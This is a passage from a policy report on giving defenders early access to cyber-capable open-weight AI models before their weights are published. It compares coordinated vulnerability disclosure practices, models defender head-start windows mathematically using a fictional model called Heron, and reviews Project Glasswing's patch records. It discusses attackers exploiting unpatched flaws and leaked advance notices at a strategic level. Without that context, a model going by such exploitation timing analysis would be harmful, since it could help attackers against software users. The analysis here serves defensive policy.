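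The 28 messages show that officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework was complete, and kept doing so afterwards. The government says it is withholding the messages because the names in them come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. This suggests that selection starts with a company's existing customers. A developer whose users mostly download weights anonymously may have no such list.

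### How firmly the open-weight exclusion is known

The order itself does not exclude anyone for publishing weights, but press reports from the days after the 4 August meeting indicate that the framework excludes open models. Axios reports that the framework does not cover them and has an explicit clause against reading it as a restriction on open models that have already been released. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same, citing three people familiar with the policy. Ramkumar and Mitchell also report an exemption.

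These four accounts are strong evidence of what officials told companies in early August. They agree with each other, and Axios' sources described a specific clause. But all four rely on unnamed people, many of whom probably attended or heard about the same meetings, so they aren't four independent confirmations.

They are weaker evidence of the rule now in force. Mitchell's sources said officials were considering whether to include open models later. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown to the public. The index doesn't settle the matter either, because Protect Democracy had asked for the version completed by 1 August, which officials could have revised since.

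The reports also differ on whose open models are exempt. Ramkumar describes an exemption for those made by US companies, while Axios and Dahlkamp and colleagues refer to open models in general. The difference may matter little in practice, because Ramkumar also says that the framework covers only closed models from the US, which would exclude Chinese open-weight models.

A model that starts out closed, as Kimi K3 did, is a harder case. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to a closed model. If a US developer offers hosted access first, its model may count as closed-source during the only period when a review could still affect the release of the weights. The reported clause protects open models after release, so it doesn't settle how the order treats a model during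 that earlier period.

Because the exemption is in the framework and not in the executive order, officials could remove it without a new order by revising the framework, which most open-weight developers have never seen.

An exemption doesn't stop a developer from volunteering, but Nolan reports that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model. The order's text allows Heron's developer to offer its model to government testers. If the framework excludes open-weight models, the developer would have to negotiate a separate agreement on how long the test lasts, how the weights are handled and which defenders get access.

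## How far does coordinated vulnerability disclosure serve as a model?

An open-weight developer that wants a review before release must decide how long it lasts, who takes part and what they must keep secret. People in software security have dealt with such questions for decades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately and publishes it after allowing time for a repair. The practice suits the individual flaws that a model finds, but it is a weaker guide to releasing the model itself, because the people who must make the repairs didn't build the model and don't control its release date.

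### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure begins when someone finds a flaw and privately sends the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) enough detail to reproduce it. The vendor checks whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, then writes and tests a patch. Everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it confidential under an embargo until the patch is ready. The vendor then releases the patch, and the vendor or the finder publishes a description, usually with a CVE number, a standard label that helps defenders check whether their systems have the flaw. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adds a phase for promoting deployment, since a patch helps only the users who install it.

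Finders can ask a coordinator for help, for example when a vendor doesn't answer or many vendors share a flaw. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the centre tries to verify the report, contacts the vendor and starts planning publication. It declines some valid reports because they are minor or because it lacks the time.

### Deadlines that end in publication

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets one of the shorter general disclosure deadlines. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* covers flaws found by that Google research team. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* covers flaws that the initiative, a programme of the security company TrendAI, acquires from researchers. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* gives the rules for linux-distros, a private mailing list for the companies and projects that package Linux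 for users.

| Body | Normal deadline | At the deadline | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | It publishes, with or without a patch | Earlier if attackers use the flaw; later if a standard or core component must change |
| Google Project Zero | 90 days to release a patch | It publishes at once if there is no patch, or 30 days after a patch | 7 days if attackers use the flaw; 14 extra days if a patch is nearly ready |
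| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | It publishes a limited advisory with ways to reduce the risk | 30, 60 or 90 days if an earlier patch was faulty |
| Openwall's linux-distros list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | The reporter posts the details publicly | The list asks reporters not to request more time |

A vendor has little reason to fix a flaw that is still secret, because the repair takes engineers away from other work and customers bear most of the risk of an attack. A deadline changes this, because on a known date customers will learn that the product is unsafe and that the vendor had time to fix it. The finder can publish without the vendor's consent, so the threat is credible. CERT/CC adds that without qualified disclosure, frustrated finders often publish on their own to force a repair.

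Some evidence suggests that shorter deadlines lead vendors to fix bugs faster. In *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs Resulting from Incomplete Patches*, the Zero Day Initiative credits cutting its deadline from 180 to 120 days with helping to reduce the time vendors took to fix bugs. However, the programme is judging its own policy, and other things may have sped up repairs in the same years.

The linux-distros limit is so short because the list is used late in the disclosure process. Reporters of Linux kernel flaws must wait for the kernel team's fix before they write to the list, so its members only have to package that fix. Openwall counted 139 embargoed reports from January to October 2026, with a median embargo of 6.7 days. Embargoes sometimes exceed the limit, and the longest lasted almost 58 days.

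Flaws can be disclosed in stages. Openwall lets a reporter publish the description of a flaw and hold back working attack code for up to 30 more days. Willis (2025) describes a trial in which Project Zero announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, that it has done so, naming the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. This is meant to alert companies further down the supply chain, which have to build a supplier's patch into their own products before users get it.

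### Embargoes in the age of AI

An embargo protects users only while nobody else finds the flaw, and AI has made it more likely that someone will. GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop environment for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August 2026, though it says the shorter period would probably have suited it anyway. The Linux kernel project goes further and immediately discloses reports that appear to be AI-generated, on the assumption that attackers with similar tools already know about the flaws. GNOME rejected that policy as extreme and unkind to maintainers. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes another maintainer, Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to stop embargoing AI-found flaws, partly because of the number of reports.

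Fixing a flaw can also reveal it, because open-source projects write their fixes in public. Some Linux developers rely on outsiders not noticing that a small change repairs a serious flaw. In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, jefftk describes a 2026 case in which someone noticed and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. If Heron's partners spend 28 days repairing open-source software, anyone can watch the changes and use an older model to work out which flaws they fix. The partners' head start over attackers could therefore be shorter than 28 days, even if Heron's weights stay secret.

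### Telling some defenders first

Disclosure programmes have long given selected defenders advance notice. CERT/CC may inform experts, its sponsors and critical infrastructure operators it believes to be at risk. The Zero Day Initiative may send protection filters to TrendAI's paying customers when it notifies the affected vendor.

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which began in 2008, tells security companies about flaws shortly before the monthly patches, so that their products can block attacks from the day the patches appear. Early notice helps because attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixes, and many customers take days or weeks to install it. Microsoft now gives new members six hours' notice, members with a proven record 24 hours, and experienced members five days. A further tier is by invitation only.

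The programme has leaked before. Microsoft's *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure* records that in 2012 the company expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaching its confidentiality agreement. A more damaging leak may have followed in 2025, involving SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. InnovationAus' *Chinese hackers may have found SharePoint flaws via alert* reports that members received notices about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Microsoft saw the first attempts to exploit the flaws on 7 July and released a patch the next day, but ProPublica reports that hackers got around it and Microsoft had to issue another. The victims included dozens of government agencies and companies, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025).

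Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said the most likely explanation was a leak from a member, though he could not say which one. The timing supports this, because the attacks began before the patch was released and so can't have come from studying it. However, a researcher had won $100,000 for finding the flaws, so other skilled people could have found them too.

Microsoft acted on the suspicion by giving less advance information to members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025) reports that these members now get written descriptions instead of sample attack code. Microsoft also reserves the 24-hour tier for companies without such reporting duties.

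A leak from an open-weight developer's programme would do more damage than a leak from MAPP. MAPP members learn about particular flaws when the patches are almost finished, so a leak gives attackers only a few days to exploit those flaws before the patches are released. Heron's partners would start with no patches and need weeks to find the flaws. If one of them leaked the weights on the first day, attackers could use the model to search any software for flaws while the other partners were still looking.

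### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in processor design that let one program read another program's data, required repairs from many companies at once. Project Zero reported them to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Its 90-day deadline would have expired at the end of August, but operating systems, browsers and cloud services all needed changes, so the participants agreed to publish on 9 January 2018 instead. Outsiders then worked out what was happening from public changes to Linux, and the companies published on 3 January, 216 days after the first report.

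Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and other large firms had time to prepare. Some of Intel's Chinese customers, including Lenovo, also knew in advance, but Intel didn't inform the US government's computer emergency team. Intel later told members of Congress that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws. Many smaller cloud providers and CERT/CC learned of the flaws along with the public. CERT/CC at first advised people to replace their processors, then changed its advice to installing updates.

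The long embargo gave the largest firms time for difficult engineering, and a shorter one would not have worked. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, concedes that 14 days may not be enough for many processor flaws, and says that almost none were reported to the list. But participants were chosen more for their business relationships than for their need. A small cloud provider had the same flaw as Amazon, and its customers were just as exposed on 3 January. The developer of an open-weight model would also be tempted to start with the companies it already knows.

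### What governments do with early knowledge

Intel's silence looks like an oversight, but governments have their own uses for unrepaired flaws. Police and intelligence agencies can use them to break into a suspect's phone or a foreign network until the flaws are fixed.

The US government uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose security flaws or keep them secret. Under the White House's November 2017 charter, agencies must submit a flaw for review if they have newly discovered or obtained it and it isn't publicly known. A board from several departments, including the security agencies, then weighs the benefit of fixing the flaw against its value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The charter favours disclosure in most cases, but the board may keep a flaw secret and must reconsider that choice every year. Agreements with private companies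 or foreign partners can also restrict what the government discloses. The government reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but didn't say how many it kept secret.

The process matters for a consultation window because a model that finds flaws is useful to both sides of that board. The NSA, the board's secretariat, also has a leading role in deciding which models Executive Order 14409 covers. Suppose government testers using Heron find a browser flaw on 10 March. If they tell the browser's maker that day, it has 58 days before the weights are released. If the government keeps the flaw for its own use, the maker might not learn of it until a partner reports it in April or an attacker exploits it in May. The order doesn't specify what officials should do with flaws they find during a review.

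Since September 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report flaws in those products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) cites research by the consultant Dakota Cary, who found that the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, can access whatever companies report. It also reports that 12 of 19 Chinese companies in MAPP are official "technical support units" for the Chinese authorities. This explains why Microsoft restricted access for companies that must report flaws to their governments, though it doesn't prove that any of them passed on the SharePoint flaws.

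The rules require suppliers to report flaws in their own products to the ministry, but only encourage independent researchers to report. So a Chinese model developer that finds flaws in foreign open-source software doesn't automatically have to report them, while a Chinese phone maker that uses the same model to find flaws in its own phones does.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires reports at a later stage. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are actively exploiting it. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. At least one attacker already knows about such a flaw, so the reports give officials less new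 information that they could exploit. Most flaws that Heron's partners find would never trigger this duty if the partners fixed them before attackers exploited them.

### Weaknesses in cryptography without a patch

A harder case for coordinated disclosure became public on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't say that the government was the first outsider to know. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and gave no date for publishing the details.

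Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer confirmed the discovery was valid but referred questions about the missing details to the NSA. This suggests the NSA had a large say over publication, although the companies described only consultation.

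No single vendor can repair a weakness in the mathematics, so every bank, browser maker and government that uses the affected method has to move to another one. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's target for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. An ordinary embargo would run out long before then. CERT/CC allows more time when a standard has to change, but its policy sets no limit for such cases.

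Secrecy about the details also caused alarm. On 2 December US agencies had said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", while the NSA told operators of the most sensitive networks to speed up their migration, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks had only days left. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, call the later statements an effort to avoid another chaotic week. Defenders could still act without the details, because a safer replacement already existed. Someone who hears only that a model good at finding flaws will come out next month has no equally clear first step.

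Anthropic handled another discovery more traditionally. One of its researchers used Mythos Preview to develop an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The company shared the attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026, then coordinated the announcement with the release of its results. The usual practice suited this case because HAWK had identifiable designers who could respond.

Both companies said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards are practical only when the company hosts the model. If an open-weight model could rediscover the weakness, keeping the mathematics secret would protect no one once the weights were public.

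### Where the analogy breaks down

The main argument for disclosure deadlines is that they put pressure on the vendor, who can repair the flaw. Changing an open-weight model doesn't repair a browser, so Heron's deadline puts pressure on software makers who never agreed to it, some of whom may not know that Heron exists. If they are late, their users suffer, and Heron's developer can still release the model. The argument therefore doesn't justify any particular date for publishing weights.

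In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw is usually independent of the vendor, and a coordinator such as CERT/CC can set the disclosure date in the interest of the wider community. With an open-weight model, the developer holds the information, chooses the release date and benefits commercially from keeping to it. A government could appoint an outside coordinator to recommend a release date and publish its reasons. If the decision were binding, however, the coordinator would be licensing releases.

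Disclosure rules also deal with one flaw at a time, whereas Z.ai's ledger for GLM-5.3 lists 2,436. Each flaw needs its own report and has its own deadline, which may fall after the model's release. If one of Heron's partners reports a flaw on 9 April, the first day of early access, a 45-day deadline would fall on 24 May and a 90-day deadline on 8 July, both after the weights come out on 7 May. A vendor that uses its full 90 days would meet Project Zero's standard, but anyone with Heron could have found the flaw during the last 62 of those days.

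An open-weight developer cannot do the equivalent of publishing a description of a vulnerability while holding back the attack code, because published weights contain everything the model can do. The developer therefore has to complete any staged release before publishing the weights.

Several procedural rules carry over to open-weight releases. A fixed date known in advance lets defenders plan, and a rule that publication goes ahead without a response keeps a slow reviewer from blocking a release. Exceptions can be written down beforehand. One could cover a model whose capabilities attackers already have from a substitute, since further delay would mostly hold back defenders. Openwall's limits on use could also apply to early-access partners. Its members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users and, in rare cases, to protect their own essential infrastructure, and they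 must report any leak at once.

The confidentiality rules would need to change so that a bank that uses Heron to find a flaw in someone else's software can tell the maintainer immediately, even if the model is still secret. Otherwise the embargo would delay the repairs it is meant to allow.

Project Zero gives a vendor 14 extra days only if it will have a patch ready within that time. Heron's developer could likewise agree to wait longer for named repairs with a completion date, and decline requests based on general unease about the model.

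## When does early access protect defenders, in theory?

Early access protects defenders if they finish their repairs before attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere and before the developer publishes the weights. Two papers from 2026 model this condition mathematically. In both, a head start often helps, but its value depends on both its length and how quickly defenders work. Neither paper measured the rates that most affect its results, so their models are more useful for seeing which factors matter than for choosing a release date.

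### The deadline for a single flaw

Both papers draw on *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), in which Arora, Telang and Xu modelled how long to keep a software flaw secret. A coordinator acting in the public interest, such as CERT/CC, sets a deadline for publishing the flaw, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. If the coordinator publishes at once, attackers learn of the flaw before a patch exists. If it never publishes, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and attackers may find the flaw on their own. The best deadline falls between these extremes, giving the vendor time to write a patch while keeping pressure on it to do so.

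*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* studied how quickly vendors respond to vulnerabilities, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. Its results suggest that pressure from disclosure leads vendors to release patches sooner.

According to *The Oracle's Gambit*, one of the two 2026 papers, a disclosure deadline works under three conditions. Attackers must not already know the flaw, vendors must patch it faster than attackers can rediscover it, and users must install the patch before attackers can reverse-engineer it to build an exploit. AI makes all three harder to meet. Defenders can regain some of the lost time if they get the better model before attackers do.

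In the older model, a disclosure deadline makes vendors work faster. The 2026 models leave out this effect and assume that defenders work at the same speed however long the window is. Because defenders in these models never put off repairs when they have more time, long windows probably look better than they would be in practice.

### Four ways to release a model

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* compares four policies for a developer whose finished model is useful to both attackers and defenders:

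- keep the model under controlled access, for example as a hosted service;
- give it to selected defenders first, then publish the weights;
- publish the weights immediately with default safeguards;
- publish the weights immediately with minimal restrictions.

The paper scores each policy by the benefits of access, minus the harm from attacks and a one-time loss for publishing weights, which nobody can take back. It separates capable attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from opportunistic ones, who mostly use whatever is easy to get. Capable attackers can remove a published model's safeguards, but the safeguards may still deter opportunistic ones.

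Whether a defender-first window creates a head start depends on three quantities:

- *s* is the rate at which capable attackers obtain a substitute. The paper assumes 0.95 a year, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years.
- *m* is the rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection. The paper assumes 2.5 a year, or an average of 146 days.
- *t* is the length of the window in years.

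The substitution rate, *s*, adds up the rates of every route to a similar model, including theft, resold access and a foreign release. If theft had a rate of 0.30 a year and rival releases 0.65, *s* would be 0.95. A model might substitute for Heron at finding flaws but not at running a whole attack.

### The chance of a head start

The model assumes that each side's chance of succeeding on a given day stays the same however long it has been trying. Consider a moment *x* years into the window. The probability density for defenders finishing at that moment is *m*e^(−*mx*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−*sx*). Multiplying the two and integrating from the start of the window to its end gives the chance that defenders finish first:

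P = *m*/(*m*+*s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m*+*s*)*t*))

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side succeeds before publication. The fraction in front is the chance that the defender succeeds first.

The table shows what would happen if defenders had the model for 14, 30 or 90 days. These periods come from the negotiations over the US executive order, where they were for government testing. Percentages are rounded to whole numbers.

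| Window | Defenders finish first | Attackers get a substitute first | Publication comes first | Defenders finish first, if deployment takes 30 days on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | 3% | 88% | 37% |
| 30 days | 18% | 7% | 75% | 61% |
| 90 days | 42% | 16% | 43% | 89% |

All but the last column use the paper's illustrative rates, which describe one typical deployment by a selected defender and are not forecasts for any real model. Heron's 28 days would give about a 17% chance of finishing in time, so roughly one in six of its partners could expect to do so if they all worked at this rate.

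When the window is short, slow repairs limit protection far more than attackers' access to substitutes does. If attackers could not get a substitute at all, the figure for a 30-day window would rise only from 17.9% to 18.6%. Doubling the window to 60 days would raise it to 31%, while keeping the 30-day window and cutting the average deployment time from 146 days to 30 would raise it to 61%. A developer that can offer a month of early access may therefore do more good by helping its partners repair faster than by adding a few weeks.

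In practice, repairs often take longer than that. *SoK* (2026) found that in a sample of Zero Day Initiative cases, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

Longer windows eventually stop helping because attackers may get a substitute before defenders finish. With the assumed rates, even an unlimited window gives defenders at most a 72% chance of finishing first. This maximum can be much lower. In one of the paper's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so a full year of exclusive access gives defenders only an 11% chance.

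The assumption of a constant daily chance also matters because it allows some defenders to finish within days, whereas real repairs have unavoidable steps such as testing. If every deployment took exactly 30 days, a 14-day window would protect nobody and a 31-day window would succeed about 92% of the time, so a few extra days could determine whether the window works at all.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends tying release to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source components covered, rather than to a fixed date. Milestones would show whether defenders have used early access to protect systems, but without a deadline, one slow partner could hold up the release.

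### When restriction delays the wrong people

Withholding a model also delays defenders the developer has not selected, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software. These defenders may look for substitutes too, but they often have less money and fewer options than a state agency, which could steal a model or buy access through intermediaries. The paper assumes these defenders obtain a substitute at a rate of 0.70 a year, an average wait of 1.43 years.

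With these rates, a capable attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute after one year of restriction, compared with 50% for an unselected defender. The paper calls this "access inversion". Whenever attackers find substitutes faster, restriction gives them more expected time with the capability than it gives defenders. The proof gives more weight to earlier years, but the result depends only on which rate is higher.

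Immediate release would give everyone access. It would raise the capable attacker's chance of having the capability at the one-year mark by 39 percentage points and the defender's by 50. If both find the model equally useful, release helps the defender more.

This does not settle whether to release the model. An opportunistic attacker may have almost no chance of getting a substitute, in which case release would add nearly 100 points. The result for capable attackers also reverses if defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and attackers at only 0.2. Release then adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' expected capability as to the defenders'.

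Access inversion is a stronger argument against withholding a model for years than against a short review. After 30 days, the capable attacker has a 7.5% chance of holding a substitute and the unselected defender has a 5.6% chance, so a month's delay affects both groups about equally.

The argument against a window is stronger if an attacker already has an adequate substitute for the model when the window opens. Early access then cannot give the selected defenders a head start over that attacker, and the delay keeps the model from everyone else who could have used it for defence. Attackers may often have a substitute for an open-weight model, since the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks. The window can still protect against attackers who don't have one.

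### What 2,048 sets of assumptions show

The formula for a head start covers only timing. Ranking the four policies also requires values for misuse, wider access, delay and irreversible release. With the paper's baseline values, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.067. Immediate release with safeguards is close behind at −1.112, followed by controlled access at −1.459 and minimally restricted release at −1.955. The paper considered only windows of up to two years and cautions against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation.

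Because the baseline values are assumptions, the paper also compares the policies under 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly across chosen ranges. Publishing immediately with safeguards ranked first in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3%, and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. Nobody knows how likely each combination is, so these percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is right.

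The choice of ranges changes the shares considerably. Controlled access won 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. Publishing with safeguards won the most cases every time, but with the wider ranges its lead over controlled access shrank to about one percentage point. Someone could support either policy by choosing suitable ranges.

The simulation's patterns are more informative than its totals. The share won by controlled access rose from 2.5% in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. It fell only from 25.3% with the slowest attacker substitution to 12.9% with the fastest. So the case for keeping a model closed may depend more on how much harm casual attackers would do than on how quickly a foreign intelligence service could find an alternative.

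The simulation gives only modest support for defender-first windows over immediate release with safeguards. The window ranked first in 642 cases, but in 118 of them it led by less than 0.01 on the paper's scale, where the typical margin between first and second place was 0.227. In a real decision, a small drawback that the model omits could reverse these near ties.

### A race between patches and exploits

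*The Oracle's Gambit* models repair in more detail, as a game in which the developer first chooses the length of the window. A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three flaws in weekly rounds. The defender must find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.

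Each step has a chance of success every week, and better models raise that chance. The table adds up the average waits for a single flaw to show why it matters who has the new model. It uses the paper's rates for two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 and the newer Mythos Preview, and leaves out the shortcut through a shipped patch.

| Models in use | Defender ships a patch after | Attacker has an exploit after |
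|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 13 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |

If the attacker and defender both get the new model, both become faster, but the attacker gains more because the defender has more steps to complete and the model improved most at building exploits. Users also install patches no faster than before. If only the defender gets the new model, the patch comes out before the exploit.

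The full game gives a similar result. When both sides moved together through five models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's score barely changed, from −13.8 to −13.2. A score of −1 is roughly a week's damage from an exploit that no one has patched. When the attacker stayed one model behind, the defender's score improved to −9.5 and the frequency of attacks fell to 0.26. In this game, defenders benefit from having a more capable model than attackers but gain little when both sides' models improve together.

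For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best early-access window was 12 weeks with one flaw and 24 weeks with two. When the paper varied its estimates of the models' abilities, some early access was still better than none in 80% to 95% of runs.

The evidence for having a window is stronger than the evidence for making it 24 weeks long. That length depends on the penalty for delay, which the paper set at 5% of a week's full damage for each week of waiting. A higher penalty shortens the best window. The weekly chances are also estimates. They come from five simulated experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who read benchmark results and guessed how often each step would succeed. All five ran on GPT-5.1, so they may share errors that varying the estimates would miss, since it captures only the disagreement among them.

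The game's main case is Mythos Preview, but the game fits open-weight releases better than hosted ones because its attacker gets the new model's full abilities on the day the window ends.

Attackers may need time before they can run published weights. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI processors, which many attackers and defenders lack. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* tested delays of up to nine months between publication and use, with its other values held at baseline. Immediate release with safeguards did better than a defender-first window only when defenders could use the weights sooner than capable attackers could.

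The two papers simplify attackers' behavior in different ways. In the game, the attacker cannot get a substitute and must wait for publication. This overstates the value of a long window if rivals are about to release similar models. The model behind the head-start formula includes substitutes, but it treats deployment as one step and leaves out what attackers learn from the defenders' repairs. As *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) points out, attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, but they could see every vulnerability that Anthropic's early-access partners published.

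### Leaks, failed repairs and backlogs

Neither model accounts for the risk that a selected defender leaks the weights. The head-start formula can include this risk by adding a leak rate to *s*. If Heron had 50 partners and each leaked at a rate of 0.02 a year, *s* would rise by 1.0. With the paper's other rates, the chance of a head start in a 30-day window would fall only from 17.9% to 17.2%, but the maximum chance, approached in long windows, would fall from 72% to 56%. The risk of a leak grows with both the number of partners and the length of the window.

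A leak would do more harm than the small change for a 30-day window indicates, because attackers would have Heron itself. A developer choosing partners has to weigh this risk against the protection each one adds.

Both models also assume that finished repairs work, but a first repair can fail. Microsoft, for example, had to replace a patch after the SharePoint attacks. If one in five repairs failed, the 18% chance in a 30-day window would fall to about 14%. The loss could be larger in practice, because a faulty patch can show attackers where to look while users believe they are safe.

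Another problem is that the game includes at most three flaws, and the head-start formula uses the same deployment rate however many repairs are waiting. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue that grows when reports arrive faster than an organisation can handle them. An overloaded team also gets worse at deciding which flaws are urgent, so a dangerous one may wait behind many minor ones.

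Suppose one of Heron's partners receives 100 valid reports a week and can repair 25. After 28 days, it has fixed 100 flaws and 300 are waiting. If it keeps searching at the same pace, another four weeks will double the backlog. The extra time would reduce the backlog only if the partner searched less or found more people to make repairs.

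## How fast do defenders turn early access into protection?

With current models, defenders find flaws within days or weeks. Fixing them often takes months, and users then have to install the fixes. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026. Its partners use a hosted model, so they have never had to work against a date when the weights would become public. But confirming and fixing a flaw takes the same work whichever model found it, so Glasswing's record of fixes is a reasonable guide to what an open-weight developer's partners could do.

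### How Project Glasswing works

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. They could use it to search their own code and the open-source code they depend on, and to test their systems by attacking them.

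Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the free usage runs out, participants pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. An open-weight developer that hands over a model also has to decide who pays for computing power, because partners without enough of it can't search much code in a month.

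On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at about 200. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a broader programme for security professionals that also covers newer models.

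The partners' access therefore has no fixed end date, but partners of Heron, the fictional open-weight model, would lose their advantage over the public after 28 days.

### Companies that repair their own code

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. After one month, most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. The update doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners fixed, so the 10,000 figure is evidence of fast discovery but little evidence of protection.

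Mozilla's record is more useful because it covers fixes. A single version of Firefox fixed all 271 flaws that Mozilla found with Mythos Preview. Mozilla maintains the code, decides when to release new versions and can update users' browsers automatically, so it rarely has to wait for anyone else.

Mozilla also didn't need early access to get started. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

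Another partner, the security company Palo Alto Networks, included more than five times its usual number of patches in one release. Quartz (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that both it and Mozilla said their standard processes would not have found so many flaws. These are the participants' own accounts, and Anthropic chose which successes to include in its update, but released patches are harder to exaggerate than counts of suspected flaws.

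Companies can also patch flaws quickly with models that anyone can buy. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product called Claude Security, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic thinks the patching went faster than in its open-source work mainly because the companies were fixing their own code.

### The open-source backlog

Anthropic also searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities itself and reports them to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes the counts on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) preserves the figures for 22 May, which allows a comparison between the two dates.

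| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low partly because most reports were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, and it expected many more patches soon. The share of reports patched has since risen only from 6% to 12%.

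Maintainers have now had more than five months to fix the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have no known patch. The true share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has withdrawn some reports and can miss fixes that maintainers don't announce.

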